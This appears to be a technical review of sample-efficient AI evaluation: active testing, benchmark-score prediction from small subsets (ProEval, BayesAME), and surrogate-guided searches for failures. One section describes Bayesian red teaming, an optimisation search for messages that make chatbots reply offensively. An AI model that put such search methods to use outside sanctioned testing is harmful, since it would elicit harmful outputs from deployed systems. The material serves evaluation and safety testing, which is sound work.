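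The regret bounds also weaken as the dimension grows. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, each doubling of the number of tests lowers the standard bound on average regret by about 22% in two dimensions but only about 0.2% in 768 dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Iwazaki's improved bound has a better rate, but its hidden constants depend on the dimension, and Iwazaki notes that the bound can become useless if the dimension grows even slowly with the number of tests.

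A search might still work on real embeddings if only a few directions mattered, since real embeddings are not random points. Chew and colleagues provide some evidence. They scored 5,014 prompts by how well a language model solved mathematics problems with them, then used different methods to search the recorded scores for the best prompt. With most standard acquisition functions, the search stopped improving within the first 50 rounds and did no better than random search. In a separate seven-dimensional task of choosing training settings, methods based on Gaussian processes generally beat the alternatives.

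A local search did far better on the prompts. It considered only the nearest neighbours of the best prompt so far, doubling the size of this neighbourhood after a success and halving it after a failure. Versions that tested five prompts per round got closest to the best prompt within 200 rounds, but they used five times as many tests. When the goal is to discover failures, a local search may examine one group of failures thoroughly and never reach the others.

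The embeddings themselves varied in many directions. In the 128-dimensional version, about 95 directions were needed to account for 95% of the variation between prompts. The scores could still have depended on only a few of those directions. The experiment also had almost no noise and looked for the best prompt instead of the worst failure, so its results may not carry over directly to safety testing.

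#### Settings estimated from the same data

The formulas treat the prior variance, length-scale and noise variance as known. The evaluator usually picks the values that make the observed results most probable and then treats them as certain, which makes the stated uncertainty too small. The problem is worst at the start. Branke and colleagues point out that if all the initial inputs are far apart, the evaluator cannot detect a short length-scale from the data. In a small comparison on standard test functions at their seminar, the choice of initial inputs and the early estimates of such settings often dominated performance over the first 20% to 40% of the budget, and no configuration was consistently the best.

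The evaluator can check calibration by cross-validation, counting how many held-out results fall within their 95% intervals, whose width includes the noise variance. This check is less reliable after a search for the worst case, because most of the tests come from regions where the surrogate predicted failures. The intervals could be accurate there and much too narrow elsewhere. Reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen inputs would let the evaluator check the surrogate across the whole pool.

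## Estimating a benchmark average from few questions

An evaluator who only wants a model's average score can test it on a small part of a benchmark and predict the rest. Researchers usually judge prediction methods by replaying recorded results. They take a benchmark that many AI models have already answered in full, choose one model as the target and hide its answers. The method is given a few of those answers and estimates the average, which the researchers compare with the target's full recorded score. Most methods are also given all the answers of the other models, which serve as reference models.

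A replay takes almost no compute, so researchers can repeat it hundreds of times with different random choices and compare each estimate with the recorded score. But that score usually comes from a single run. On a benchmark of 1,534 questions, it has a standard error of up to 1.3 points as an estimate of generalised accuracy. A method can therefore come within half a point of the recorded score without estimating generalised accuracy that precisely. Researchers can also see the answers hidden from the method while they design it, so they may choose settings that work mainly on the benchmarks they tried.

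### Why deliberately chosen questions need weights

If the evaluator favours questions that the model will probably fail, a plain average of the results overstates the failure rate.

Suppose a benchmark has four questions, A to D, and the model fails only A, so its failure rate is 25%. The evaluator can test only two questions. A surrogate model predicts that A is the hardest, so the evaluator picks A first with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6. The second question is drawn from the remaining three, with their probabilities in the same proportions as before. A then has an 80% chance of being tested, and over many repetitions the plain average of the two results is a 40% failure rate.

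Active testing keeps the deliberate choice but corrects for it. A 2018 version dealt with people checking noisy labels. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed it into a general way to evaluate models with few labelled examples. The evaluator multiplies each result by a weight before averaging. With N questions in the benchmark and n tests, the weight of the m-th test is

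v_m = 1 + [(N − n) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1],

where q_m is the probability with which the evaluator picked that question from those still untested. This is the LURE estimator, short for levelled unbiased risk estimator. Under random selection q_m equals 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1. Questions that had a higher chance of selection get smaller weights. The weights all return to 1 when the evaluator has tested the whole benchmark, so the estimate then equals the full score.

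In the example, A gets a weight of 0.67 if the evaluator picks it first and 0.56 if the evaluator picks it second. The estimate is 33% with probability 0.5, 28% with probability 0.3, and 0% with probability 0.2 (when A is never picked), so its average is exactly 25%.

| Selection and estimator | Long-run average of the estimate | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 25% | 25.0 |
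| Favouring A, plain average | 40% | 20.0 |
| Favouring A, LURE weights | 25% | 12.7 |
| Favouring B by mistake, LURE weights | 25% | 31.5 |

With LURE weights, the estimate is unbiased however bad the surrogate is, but a bad surrogate makes it less precise than an estimate from random sampling. The loss of precision comes from failures on questions that had a low chance of selection, because those questions get large weights.

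Huang and colleagues estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate on nine benchmarks from 1% of the questions, using LURE as one of their baselines. With each of two simple surrogates, LURE was more accurate than random sampling on only three of the nine benchmarks. The comparison is rough because these are averages over five runs of 7 to 20 questions each, but a surrogate evidently has to be quite good before active testing improves on random sampling.

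For large language models, the surrogate itself can require a lot of compute. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found that a language model smaller than the target can serve as the surrogate. They gave it solved examples in its prompt instead of training it, and did not need to update it between tests.

Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics, sets how many questions to test from each group in a benchmark, rather than which ones. The evaluator divides the benchmark into groups and tests each in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose a model passes 95% of 800 easy questions and 50% of 200 hard ones, and the evaluator can run 100 tests. The rule assigns about 64 tests to the easy group and 36 to the hard one, though hard questions make up only a fifth of the benchmark. The evaluator then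 weights each group's average by the group's size to prevent bias. The standard error is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for random sampling, so the squared error is 37% lower.

Evaluators don't know the standard deviations before testing, so they have to predict them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that their version lowers squared error by up to 28%. Random sampling would need about 39% more questions to achieve a 28% reduction.

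### Subsets that predict the full score

Other methods use the reference models' answers to choose one subset of questions for every new target. They start by recording which reference models answered each question correctly. *Anchor Points* (2024) clusters questions with similar records, tests the most central question in each cluster and weights its result by the size of the cluster. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) fits an item response model, estimates the target's ability from the subset and predicts its results on the other questions. Its main version averages that prediction with a cluster-weighted one. *metabench* (2025) also uses item response theory, but divides the range of abilities into bins and picks the most informative question for each bin.

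*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) treats the task as an ordinary regression problem. Each reference model is one data point. Its answers to the n questions in the subset are the inputs, and its full benchmark score is the output to predict.

Their preferred technique is kernel ridge regression. For a target with answers x on the subset, the predicted full score is

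Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with k(x, xᵢ) = (x · xᵢ + 1)²,

where xᵢ lists reference model i's answers. With right-or-wrong scoring, x · xᵢ is the number of subset questions that both models answered correctly, so the formula relies most on reference models that succeeded on the same questions as the target. Squaring lets the prediction depend on pairs of questions as well as single ones. The coefficients are

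α = (K + λI)⁻¹ y,

where K holds the kernel values between reference models, y their full scores, and λ is a penalty that prevents overfitting. This is the same formula as the mean of a Gaussian process with noise variance λ, but the process now runs over models instead of questions.

To choose the subset, Bowyer and colleagues use an older algorithm called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. The algorithm first picks the question whose results reveal the most about the full score. Each later pick has the highest ratio of

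(information about the full score) / (average information about the questions already chosen).

The algorithm avoids questions that every reference model passed, because they have no relevance, and near-copies of questions already chosen, because they have high redundancy. It tends to choose questions of medium difficulty.

Bowyer and colleagues tested this with subsets of 5% to 15% of the questions, using recorded right-or-wrong scores for 448 models on seven benchmarks and about 80 models on six others. With 30 or 50 reference models, combining mRMR with kernel ridge regression gave smaller errors and better rankings than any other method they tried. With only 15, mRMR could not reliably identify the informative questions, and the clustering in tinyBenchmarks gave lower errors.

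The regression step helped more consistently than the choice of questions. Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks both improved greatly when kernel ridge regression replaced their original prediction formulas. On summarisation tasks with continuous scores, mRMR did not consistently beat choosing the best of 10,000 random subsets. For predicting pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, Anchor Points with ridge regression performed best at the larger subset sizes.

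These results mostly concern targets that resemble the reference models, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the reference models evenly from the whole range of scores. Even so, their method overestimated the weakest models and underestimated the strongest. A model that is much better than every reference model may answer every question in the subset correctly, and the regression then predicts the same score however good the model is. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using such subsets for models that score far outside the reference models' range.

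### ProEval

ProEval, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, returns to a Gaussian process over questions and takes its prior from the reference models. Let y_ij be 1 if reference model i failed question j, and 0 otherwise. With R reference models, the prior mean m_j is the share of them that failed question j, and the prior covariance between questions j and k is

k(j, k) = Σ (y_ij − m_j)(y_ik − m_k) / (R − 1),

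where the sum runs over the reference models.

Suppose two of four reference models failed questions A and B, the other two failed C, and none failed D. The predicted failure rate is 50% for A, B and C, and 0% for D. A has a correlation of 1 with B and −1 with C. If the target fails A and the surrogate assumes almost no noise, the surrogate predicts from that one result that the target will fail B and pass C.

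ProEval applies the variance-reduction rule one question at a time, without planning further ahead. Its estimate is the mean predicted failure rate over all the questions, including untested ones, so it can sometimes get close to the true rate with a handful of tests.

The same prior can also make the surrogate far too certain. In the example, D has a prior variance of zero, so no result can change the surrogate's prediction for D, not even the target failing it. Suppose every reference model passed 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions and the target fails 5% of those 600. The surrogate misses all 30 failures, so its estimate of the failure rate is 3 points too low however many questions the evaluator tests.

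#### Accuracy at a 1% budget

Huang and colleagues replayed the scores of 16 models on nine benchmarks. Using 15 of MMLU's 1,534 professional-law questions, their method estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score with an error of 0.6 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling.

The first figure is a single estimate, because ProEval makes the same choices every time, whereas the second is an average over five random samples. One estimate can land close to the truth by luck. Huang and colleagues also give results for the other 15 targets, and the averages over all 16 are more informative:

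| Method (15 law questions) | Error for Gemini 2.5 Flash (points) | Average error over 16 targets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Random questions, ProEval's prior | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| ProEval's choice of questions and prior | 0.6 | 4.6 |

On average, ProEval halved the error of random sampling, which would need about four times as many questions to match it. The prior and the choice of questions each contributed about half of the gain. ProEval was more accurate than random sampling for 14 of the 16 targets, and its error ranged from 0.2 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 13.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

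ProEval needs recorded answers to the same questions to achieve these results. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks with those answers, but on only four with text embeddings, even after Huang and colleagues had tuned the embeddings on earlier results. Including the target model's written reasoning in unmodified embeddings lowered the error on six of seven benchmarks, one of them only marginally. But this would save only on grading, since the evaluator must first run the model on every question to get its reasoning.

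#### The choice of reference models

In one experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues built the prior from each possible pair of reference models in turn. The worst pairs gave errors up to 100 times those of the best. The ratio is so large partly because a good pair can produce an almost exact estimate by luck, but in a related comparison the absolute errors also differed, from below 1 point with suitable reference models to above 10 with unsuitable ones.

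ProEval therefore clusters models by their answers on other benchmarks and uses only reference models from the target's cluster. If the cluster has fewer than three models, it gives no estimate. This would help with Gemma 3 12B, a small model whose estimate on GSM8K was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. Clustering by answers on another set of mathematics problems identifies it as an outlier.

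This safeguard requires scores for the target on other benchmarks. A completely new model has none, so ProEval uses all the reference models. That made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose error on the law questions rose only from 0.6 to 0.7 points, but that model is fairly similar to most of the others.

#### Samples to reach 1% error

Huang and colleagues also report that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer questions than its competitors to come within 1 point of the full score. On four benchmarks it often needed only one or two questions. This measure counts questions until the estimate first comes within that range, so only someone who already knows the full score can compute it.

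An estimate can meet this condition by chance and then stop meeting it as more questions are added. If a model's true failure rate is 25%, four random questions have a 42% chance of including exactly one failure. The plain average then matches the true rate, but its standard error is 22 points, so an evaluator who saw only those four answers would have no reason to stop testing.

When ProEval's estimate is within 1 point of the true average after one question, its accuracy comes almost entirely from the prior. The reference models' average must already have been close to the target's score. Such an estimate is useful if the evaluator knows in advance that the target resembles the reference models, but a single answer cannot confirm that it does.

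#### What the theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that ProEval's estimate is unbiased and that its error is bounded, assuming that the target and reference models are random draws from one Gaussian process. The theorem compares the estimate with the one ProEval would give if that process were known exactly. It does not bound the difference between the estimate and the target's true score, and it does not cover a target that isn't drawn from that process.

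The bound is also very loose. With M questions, t tests, R reference models and confidence 1 − δ, the limit on the error is √(κ + σ²) times

√( 4M [t + 1 + 2√(tL) + 2L − 2/R] / ((R − t − 2) δ) ), with L = log(4M/δ),

where κ is an upper limit on the prior variance and σ² is the noise variance. For 15 tests on the 1,534 law questions there are at most 15 reference models, so R − t − 2 is negative and the bound does not exist.

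According to Huang and colleagues, the bound becomes informative if the number of reference models grows faster than the number of questions, which they suggest may happen when a company saves many versions of a model during development. But the models must far outnumber the questions. With 95% confidence and κ = 0.25, the largest possible variance for a pass/fail result, the bound for the law questions falls below 100 percentage points only with about two million reference models. Huang and colleagues note that their estimates remain accurate even when the bound is loose, so the evidence for ProEval comes from the replays.

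### BayesAME

*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, addresses two of ProEval's weaknesses. Its estimate always equals the full benchmark score once the evaluator has tested every question, and the method determines automatically when to stop.

BayesAME puts questions with identical reference scores into one group and gives the target an unknown ability on each group. The prior mean is the reference models' average score. The covariance between two groups is

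a exp(−b d),

where d is the mean squared difference between the reference models' scores on the two groups, and the method learns a and b from the target's answers. With right-or-wrong scoring, d is simply the share of reference models that passed one group and failed the other. Every group has the same positive prior variance, including groups on which all the reference models agree, so the target's answers can always change the prediction.

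#### Choosing questions or sampling at random

When nearly every question has its own pattern of reference scores, BayesAME adds the scores it has observed to its predictions for the untested questions and divides by the size of the benchmark. It chooses the next question by information gain,

½ log( variance of the average before the test / expected variance after it ),

which favours the same questions as ProEval's variance rule. Cordero Encinar and colleagues also tried choosing questions in batches, with similar results.

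Often, however, many questions share a pattern. Five reference models with right-or-wrong scores can produce at most 2⁵ = 32 patterns, so 1,000 questions would fall into a few large groups. The target may do well on some questions in a group and badly on others, and a poor prediction for a large group has a large effect on the average. If the number of patterns is more than 10 below the number of questions, BayesAME therefore selects questions at random and uses a different estimate:

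sample average + (average prediction over all questions − average prediction over tested questions).

Suppose a benchmark has 700 easy and 300 hard questions, and a random sample of 50 happens to contain 30 easy and 20 hard. The model answers 27 of the easy and 8 of the hard questions correctly, so the sample average is 70%. If the surrogate predicts 90% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, its average prediction is 75% for the whole benchmark and 70% for the sample. The estimate is 70 + (75 − 70) = 75%, which corrects for the sample's larger share of hard questions. If the surrogate's predictions were useless and the same for every question, the correction would be zero and the estimate would equal the sample average.

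The margin of 10 is a practical choice. Cordero Encinar and colleagues noticed that active selection gave biased estimates when almost all patterns were unique but one group was much larger than the rest. A margin of 10 avoided this bias on every benchmark they tried, but other benchmarks may need a different margin.

#### When to stop

BayesAME stops when two conditions hold. First, the estimate must have stayed within a small range (0.5 points in the experiments) over the last 30 questions. Second, the 95% credible interval for the full score must be narrower than a limit the evaluator sets (between 0.5 and 3 points in the experiments). Neither condition requires knowing the full score, so an evaluator could use the rule on a new model.

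The rule relies on the interval having the right width. If the target behaves differently from the reference models in a way the prior does not allow for, the interval can narrow too early and the estimate may settle on a wrong value. Greater precision also leaves fewer questions to skip. With random sampling at 50% accuracy, an interval 2 points wide requires about 1,580 of the 1,890 MMLU-Pro questions in the study.

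Another version of BayesAME evaluates several targets together and uses each target's answers to help predict the others'. It first tests all of them on the same random 10% of the questions. This version needed fewer questions when the targets behaved alike, but it did slightly worse than separate evaluations when they did not.

### Does any of this beat random sampling?

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) questioned the value of such methods in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They found that the gains over random sampling fade when the target model is better than the reference models, so that its score must be extrapolated rather than interpolated. This is a serious objection, because developers most need to evaluate models that are better than earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues also doubted that selecting questions carefully helps, since random questions followed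 by a regression were a strong baseline.

Cordero Encinar and colleagues claim to overturn both conclusions. The studies differ a good deal in what they tested:

| | mRMR study | ProEval | BayesAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with recorded scores | 448 on seven benchmarks, about 80 on six others | 16 (14 on two image benchmarks) | 44 to 448, depending on the benchmark |
| Reference models | 15, 30 or 50 across the range of scores | Models similar to the target, or all others | 10%, 50% or 90% of the available pool |
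| Target models | All the remaining models | Each model in turn | 10 chosen at random, or the 10 best |
| Share of questions tested | 5%, 10% or 15% | Mostly 1% | Every share up to 100% |

The first column covers only the right-or-wrong scores. Bowyer and colleagues took these scores from the collection that Zhang and colleagues prepared, and the BayesAME study took one of its seven benchmarks from the same collection. The disagreement is therefore more about splits and baselines than about data.

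To test extrapolation, Cordero Encinar and colleagues used the 10 best models as targets, removed the next 20% to create a gap, and drew reference models from the rest. They repeated every experiment with 200 random seeds. The table gives their summary measure of error (lower is better) for right-or-wrong scores, using half of the reference pool.

| Benchmark | Random sample average | Random questions with regression (AIPW) | BayesAME, random questions | BayesAME | ProEval |
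|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 81.7 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 418.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.9 | 37.7 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 701.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 52.6 | 41.3 | 42.0 | 38.4 | 601.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.2 | 38.0 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 364.2 |
| MuSR | 71.3 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 353.4 |
| IFEval | 64.5 | 60.5 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 1,017.3 |

BayesAME beat the random sample average on all six benchmarks, with errors 10% to 31% lower. This is good evidence that a method can beat random sampling in extrapolation. Random sampling would need roughly 1.2 to 2.1 times as many questions to achieve the same reductions, so the saving is real but far smaller than the 8 to 65 times that Huang and colleagues report.

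However, Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a method that does much of this. Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) tests the target on random questions and predicts its other results by regression on the reference models' scores. It then applies the same correction as BayesAME in its random mode. The two methods differ only in the source of their predictions, so their similar errors are unsurprising. The Bayesian version of AIPW in the table also beat the random sample average on every benchmark. Bowyer and colleagues tested stronger targets separately and found that this kind of correction worked best for them too, although their own method was better for targets within the range.

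The evidence for choosing questions deliberately is weaker. On four of the six benchmarks in the table, too many questions shared the same reference scores, so BayesAME selected questions at random. On the other two, its active selection lowered the error by 5% and 9% compared with the random version of BayesAME.

Active selection did better when the score was the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, lowering extrapolation error by 1% to 16% on four of the five benchmarks scored this way. On a sixth benchmark, which gave partial credit for written answers, it lowered the error by 27%. Probability scores usually give almost every question a unique pattern, but they require access to the model's probabilities and do not exist in this form for an agent that either completes a task or fails.

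Cordero Encinar and colleagues conclude that continuous scores of this kind greatly improve the estimates. Part of the improvement arises because probabilities vary less between questions than zeros and ones do. For this reason, even the random sample average had a 31% lower error with continuous scores on GPQA in extrapolation. The errors for the two kinds of score are also not directly comparable, because continuous scores estimate an average probability rather than accuracy.

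The summary measure behind ProEval's very poor figures weights the error at each subset size in proportion to that size, so sizes up to 10% of the benchmark carry only 1% of the weight. ProEval aims to be accurate with 1% of the questions, but this measure mostly reflects its failure to converge on the full score as the subset grows. Cordero Encinar and colleagues also switched off the rule that lets ProEval withhold an estimate. That rule might have avoided large errors on some of the strongest models, but only by leaving the evaluator without a result for them.

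A learned prior or a fixed subset with kernel ridge regression can save many questions when the target is a new version of a familiar model. A random sample with a regression correction is safer for a model that may be stronger than all its predecessors, because the correction shrinks when the reference models are uninformative. However, even these extrapolation tests used targets from existing leaderboards, separated from the reference models by a gap of only 20% of the pool, and a new model could differ from its predecessors by more than that.

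## Searching live models for inputs that cause failure

A live search sends each chosen input to the model, rather than looking up an existing answer as a replay does. It then grades the response and uses the result to choose the next input. The evaluator can therefore test inputs that no benchmark contains, including ones written during the search. But new inputs have no answer key, so the evaluator needs an automatic way to decide which responses are failures.

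### Bayesian red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a Gaussian process to find many different messages that make a chatbot respond offensively. Their method, Bayesian red teaming, needs only the chatbot's outputs.

The search starts from a pool of candidate messages, taken from dialogue datasets or written by a language model. A classifier gives each exchange an offensiveness score f(u) between −1 and 1, where u is the user's message. A score above 0 counts as a failure. After testing some random messages, the search fits a Gaussian process that predicts the scores of untested messages from their embeddings.

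A search for high scores alone might return thousands of near-copies of one message. Lee and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for similarity, so the value of a candidate is

f(u) − λ × Self-BLEU(failures found so far, plus u).

BLEU measures how many of a text's words and word pairs also occur in other texts. Self-BLEU compares each text in a set with the rest and averages the scores, so a lower value means more varied wording. The search adjusts λ as it runs, based on how varied the failures it has found are.

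The next test is the one with the highest expected improvement in this value. The usual target is the best result so far, which would make the search look for ever more extreme responses. Lee and colleagues instead count every past score above 0 as 0 when they set the target. Suppose the highest score so far is 0.9, and the surrogate predicts a score of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, for a new message. Without the similarity penalty, the message's expected improvement is less than 0.0001 with a target of 0.9 but 0.31 with a target of 0. The search can therefore still select messages likely to cause ordinary failures after it has found a severe one.

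The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results, so the search fits it to a spread-out subset of them. The search also tests messages in batches, using a rule that favours dissimilar messages within each batch.

A second version edits messages by replacing words with suggestions from a masked language model, which fills in missing words. One Gaussian process predicts which message in the pool could reach the highest score after editing, and another predicts the score of each edited message.

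#### Failures found with 20,000 queries

The main experiments tested BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, on five pools of messages. The table gives the percentage of 20,000 queries that the classifier counted as failures. "Input score" is the classifier's score for the message alone, which can be computed without querying the chatbot.

| Pool (number of messages) | Random | Surrogate | Highest input scores | Surrogate with input scores | Surrogate with input scores and edits |
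|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Bloom (1 million) | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 41.2 |
| Written by OPT-66B (500,000) | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 72.3 |
| ConvAI2 (116,000) | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 45.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues (63,000) | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 40.2 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue (63,000) | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 66.4 |

On the Bloom pool, random selection found about 160 failures, the plain surrogate 2,060 and the version with edits 8,240. But random selection is a weak baseline here, since testing the messages with the highest input scores found about 1,560 without a surrogate.

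The fairest test of the surrogate is to give it the input scores too and compare it with this simple ranking. The surrogate then found 59% more failures than the ranking on the Bloom pool and 27% more on the OPT pool. The two methods were close on the other three pools, but those pools had few failures left to find. For example, if 2.8% of the 63,000 messages in Empathetic Dialogues cause failures, the pool contains about 1,760 of them. The surrogate had found about 1,440, and even a perfect search could have reached only 8.8%. The large budget makes it hard to tell from these pools how quickly each method finds failures.

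The ranking did worse than random selection on GPT-3, which Lee and colleagues tested with 10,000 queries from a pool of 100,000 opening sentences. GPT-3's continuation was toxic for 34.1% of random openings but only 24.0% of those with the highest input scores. The rate was 59.1% for openings chosen by the surrogate that used the same scores. The surrogate could learn from the results how much weight to give the scores, whereas the ranking relied on them entirely.

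Editing brought the largest gains, but none of the baselines edits messages in the same way, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the surrogate from that of a much larger set of possible inputs. Two baselines write new messages using a language model that imitates messages from the pool. The better one on the Bloom pool trained on messages that had caused failures and reached 12.0%. It first needed the chatbot's responses to the entire pool, which took a million queries that do not count towards its 20,000.

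All these models are old. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the newest chatbots in the study used GPT-3.5. The experiments show that the search method can work, but the failure rates are weak evidence of how often models with later safety training fail.

### ProEval's search for failures

Huang and colleagues use ProEval's surrogate to find failures as well as to estimate averages. The simplest version searches a fixed pool of benchmark questions with the level-set rule, which picks the most uncertain question to test among those that could plausibly be failures. Two other versions generate new questions.

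The first gives a language model several questions, called anchors, that the level-set rule ranks highly. The language model is told that these questions probably make the target model fail, and is asked to write a harder question with the same features. The target then answers the new question, and the result updates the surrogate.

The generated questions tend to copy their anchors' subject matter. If the anchors are about counting apples, the new questions will be too. The second version therefore chooses a topic separately and asks the generator to transfer the anchors' difficulty to that topic. It chooses the topic with UCB1, a rule for multi-armed bandits, which are problems like that of a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play next. The standard form of the rule picks the topic with the highest value of

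(share of questions failed on the topic) + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of questions so far and n is the number on that topic. Suppose that after 50 questions, the model has failed 6 of 20 about sport and 1 of 5 about history. Sport scores 0.30 + 0.63 = 0.93 and history scores 0.20 + 1.25 = 1.45. The next question is about history, because five questions are too few to rule out a high failure rate.

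#### Failure rates

The main experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 0, with Gemini 3 Pro writing the questions. Each run had 100 steps, and Huang and colleagues report 10 runs. The new questions imitated StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions and GSM8K's school mathematics. These results are for the version with unmodified text embeddings:

| Method | Failure rate, StrategyQA style | Diversity | Failure rate, GSM8K style | Diversity |
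|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions from the pool | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Level-set search of the pool | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| Generation without guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| Generation with random topics | 20.0% | 0.71 | 5.3% | 0.73 |
| Generation from random anchors | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| Generation from selected anchors | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
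| Selected anchors and bandit topics | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

The search of the pool gives the clearest evidence, because benchmark questions already have reference answers. It found about three times as many failures as random selection on StrategyQA and four times as many on GSM8K.

Among the methods that write questions, comparing random anchors with selected ones isolates the surrogate's contribution, because the instructions were otherwise the same. Selected anchors raised the failure rate from 22.3% to 40.3% on StrategyQA-style questions and from 6.3% to 27.7% on mathematics. However, Huang and colleagues did not try anchors chosen simply because earlier models had often failed them. That would be the equivalent of ranking messages by input score, a strong baseline for Bayesian red teaming.

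The bandit's effect was inconsistent. Choosing topics slightly raised the failure rate on mathematics but lowered it to 26.0% on StrategyQA-style questions, below the 30.3% from an unguided generator. With embeddings tuned on earlier results, the failure rate was 33.0% on StrategyQA-style questions and 20.7% on mathematics, with or without topic selection.

Small differences between these rates may be due to chance. The figures may come from only three runs, because every failure rate in the study's main comparison ends in .0, .3 or .7, as do the average numbers of questions before the first failure. Averages over three runs would always produce this pattern, while averages over ten would very rarely do so. With three runs of 100 questions, the difference between 26.0% and 30.3% would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, even if all the questions were independent. The effect of selected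 anchors on mathematics is far too large to be due to chance.

Guided questions also caused higher failure rates in other target models. GPT-5 failed 5.1% of unguided StrategyQA-style questions, compared with 15.4% to 18.9% of guided ones. On mathematics, its failure rate rose from 3.2% to between 15.3% and 20.5% with guidance. The unguided StrategyQA-style baseline for Gemini 2.5 Flash may be unusually high, which would make the surrogate look less useful on this task than it is. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 30.3% of these unguided questions, while Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model, failed 20.5%. When other models wrote the unguided questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed at most 15.1%.

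### The right answer to a generated question

A generated question comes without a trusted answer. Huang and colleagues appear to use the answer from the generator, Gemini 3 Pro, as the reference, so the target counts as failing when it disagrees. To check these answers, the four co-authors independently solved 80 randomly chosen questions. Gemini 3 Pro had answered 72 of them correctly (90%, with a 95% interval of about 81% to 95%).

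On five of the other eight questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer as the generator, so the grading would miss the failure. On two, it gave a different wrong answer, which the grading would correctly count as a failure. On the last, a yes-or-no question, it gave the right answer with flawed reasoning, but the grading would wrongly count this as a failure because the generator's answer was different. Because the grading would miss more failures than it would wrongly add, Huang and colleagues conclude that the measured failure rate is a lower bound on the true one.

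Eight questions are too few to support that conclusion. The argument also assumes that the target is weaker than the generator and will usually fail wherever the generator does. If 10% of the reference answers were wrong, a target that always answered correctly would be marked wrong on those questions, giving it a measured failure rate of 10% with no real failures. In one of the study's experiments, Gemma 3 27B wrote questions for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the assumption is doubtful there.

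The 80 questions were also sampled from everything the methods generated, including questions that the target answered correctly. Wrong references are probably more common among the recorded failures, because a wrong reference can make a correct answer count as a failure. To estimate what share of the recorded failures is real, a reviewer would have to sample from those failures alone.

Huang and colleagues print only five mathematics failures as examples, and two of those questions have no correct answer. In one, a contestant answers 15 questions and gets three times as many right as wrong, which would require 3.75 wrong answers. The other gives two conditions on a person's age, but one implies 25.5 years and the other about 13.3. In a StrategyQA-style example, the question is whether a diesel generator can produce electricity without fuel. Either Gemini 2.5 Flash made an elementary mistake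 there or the reference answer was wrong.

The search can make this problem worse because an impossible question often produces a disagreement, which the surrogate and the bandit count as a success. The generator is also instructed to write ever harder questions, and it can do this by adding conditions until a question contradicts itself. For arithmetic questions, a program can partly fix the problem by computing the answer and rejecting questions whose conditions conflict. For questions about general knowledge, the evaluator needs sources or human reviewers.

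### False discoveries from a failure classifier

Bayesian red teaming has a similar problem, because its surrogate learns the classifier's score instead of a person's judgement of what is offensive. Suppose a pool contains a million messages, and the classifier wrongly flags the chatbot's harmless replies to 1,000 messages about one medical subject. A random sample of 20,000 would include about 20 of these messages. A search that found a few might test hundreds more, because the surrogate would predict high scores for similar messages. The share of false discoveries in a search can therefore be much higher than the classifier's error rate on ordinary conversations would suggest.

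For chatbots, the classifier that Lee and colleagues used scores the user's message and the reply together, so an offensive message could raise the score even if the reply was harmless. They also ran an experiment that excluded messages the classifier rated as offensive. The version with edits and input scores then found failures in 15.6% of queries on the Bloom pool, down from 41.2%, and in 21.2% on ConvAI2, down from 45.0%. Some of the excluded failures may have been genuine, since rude messages can provoke rude replies. Failures from the filtered pool are more convincing evidence of a fault in the chatbot. On the Bloom pool, the surrogate still found about twice as many of these as the simple ranking did, even without edits.

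Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier produces false positives and suggest using a stricter threshold or human annotators. A stricter threshold removes borderline cases but leaves false positives with high scores, and a search for high scores will tend to find these.

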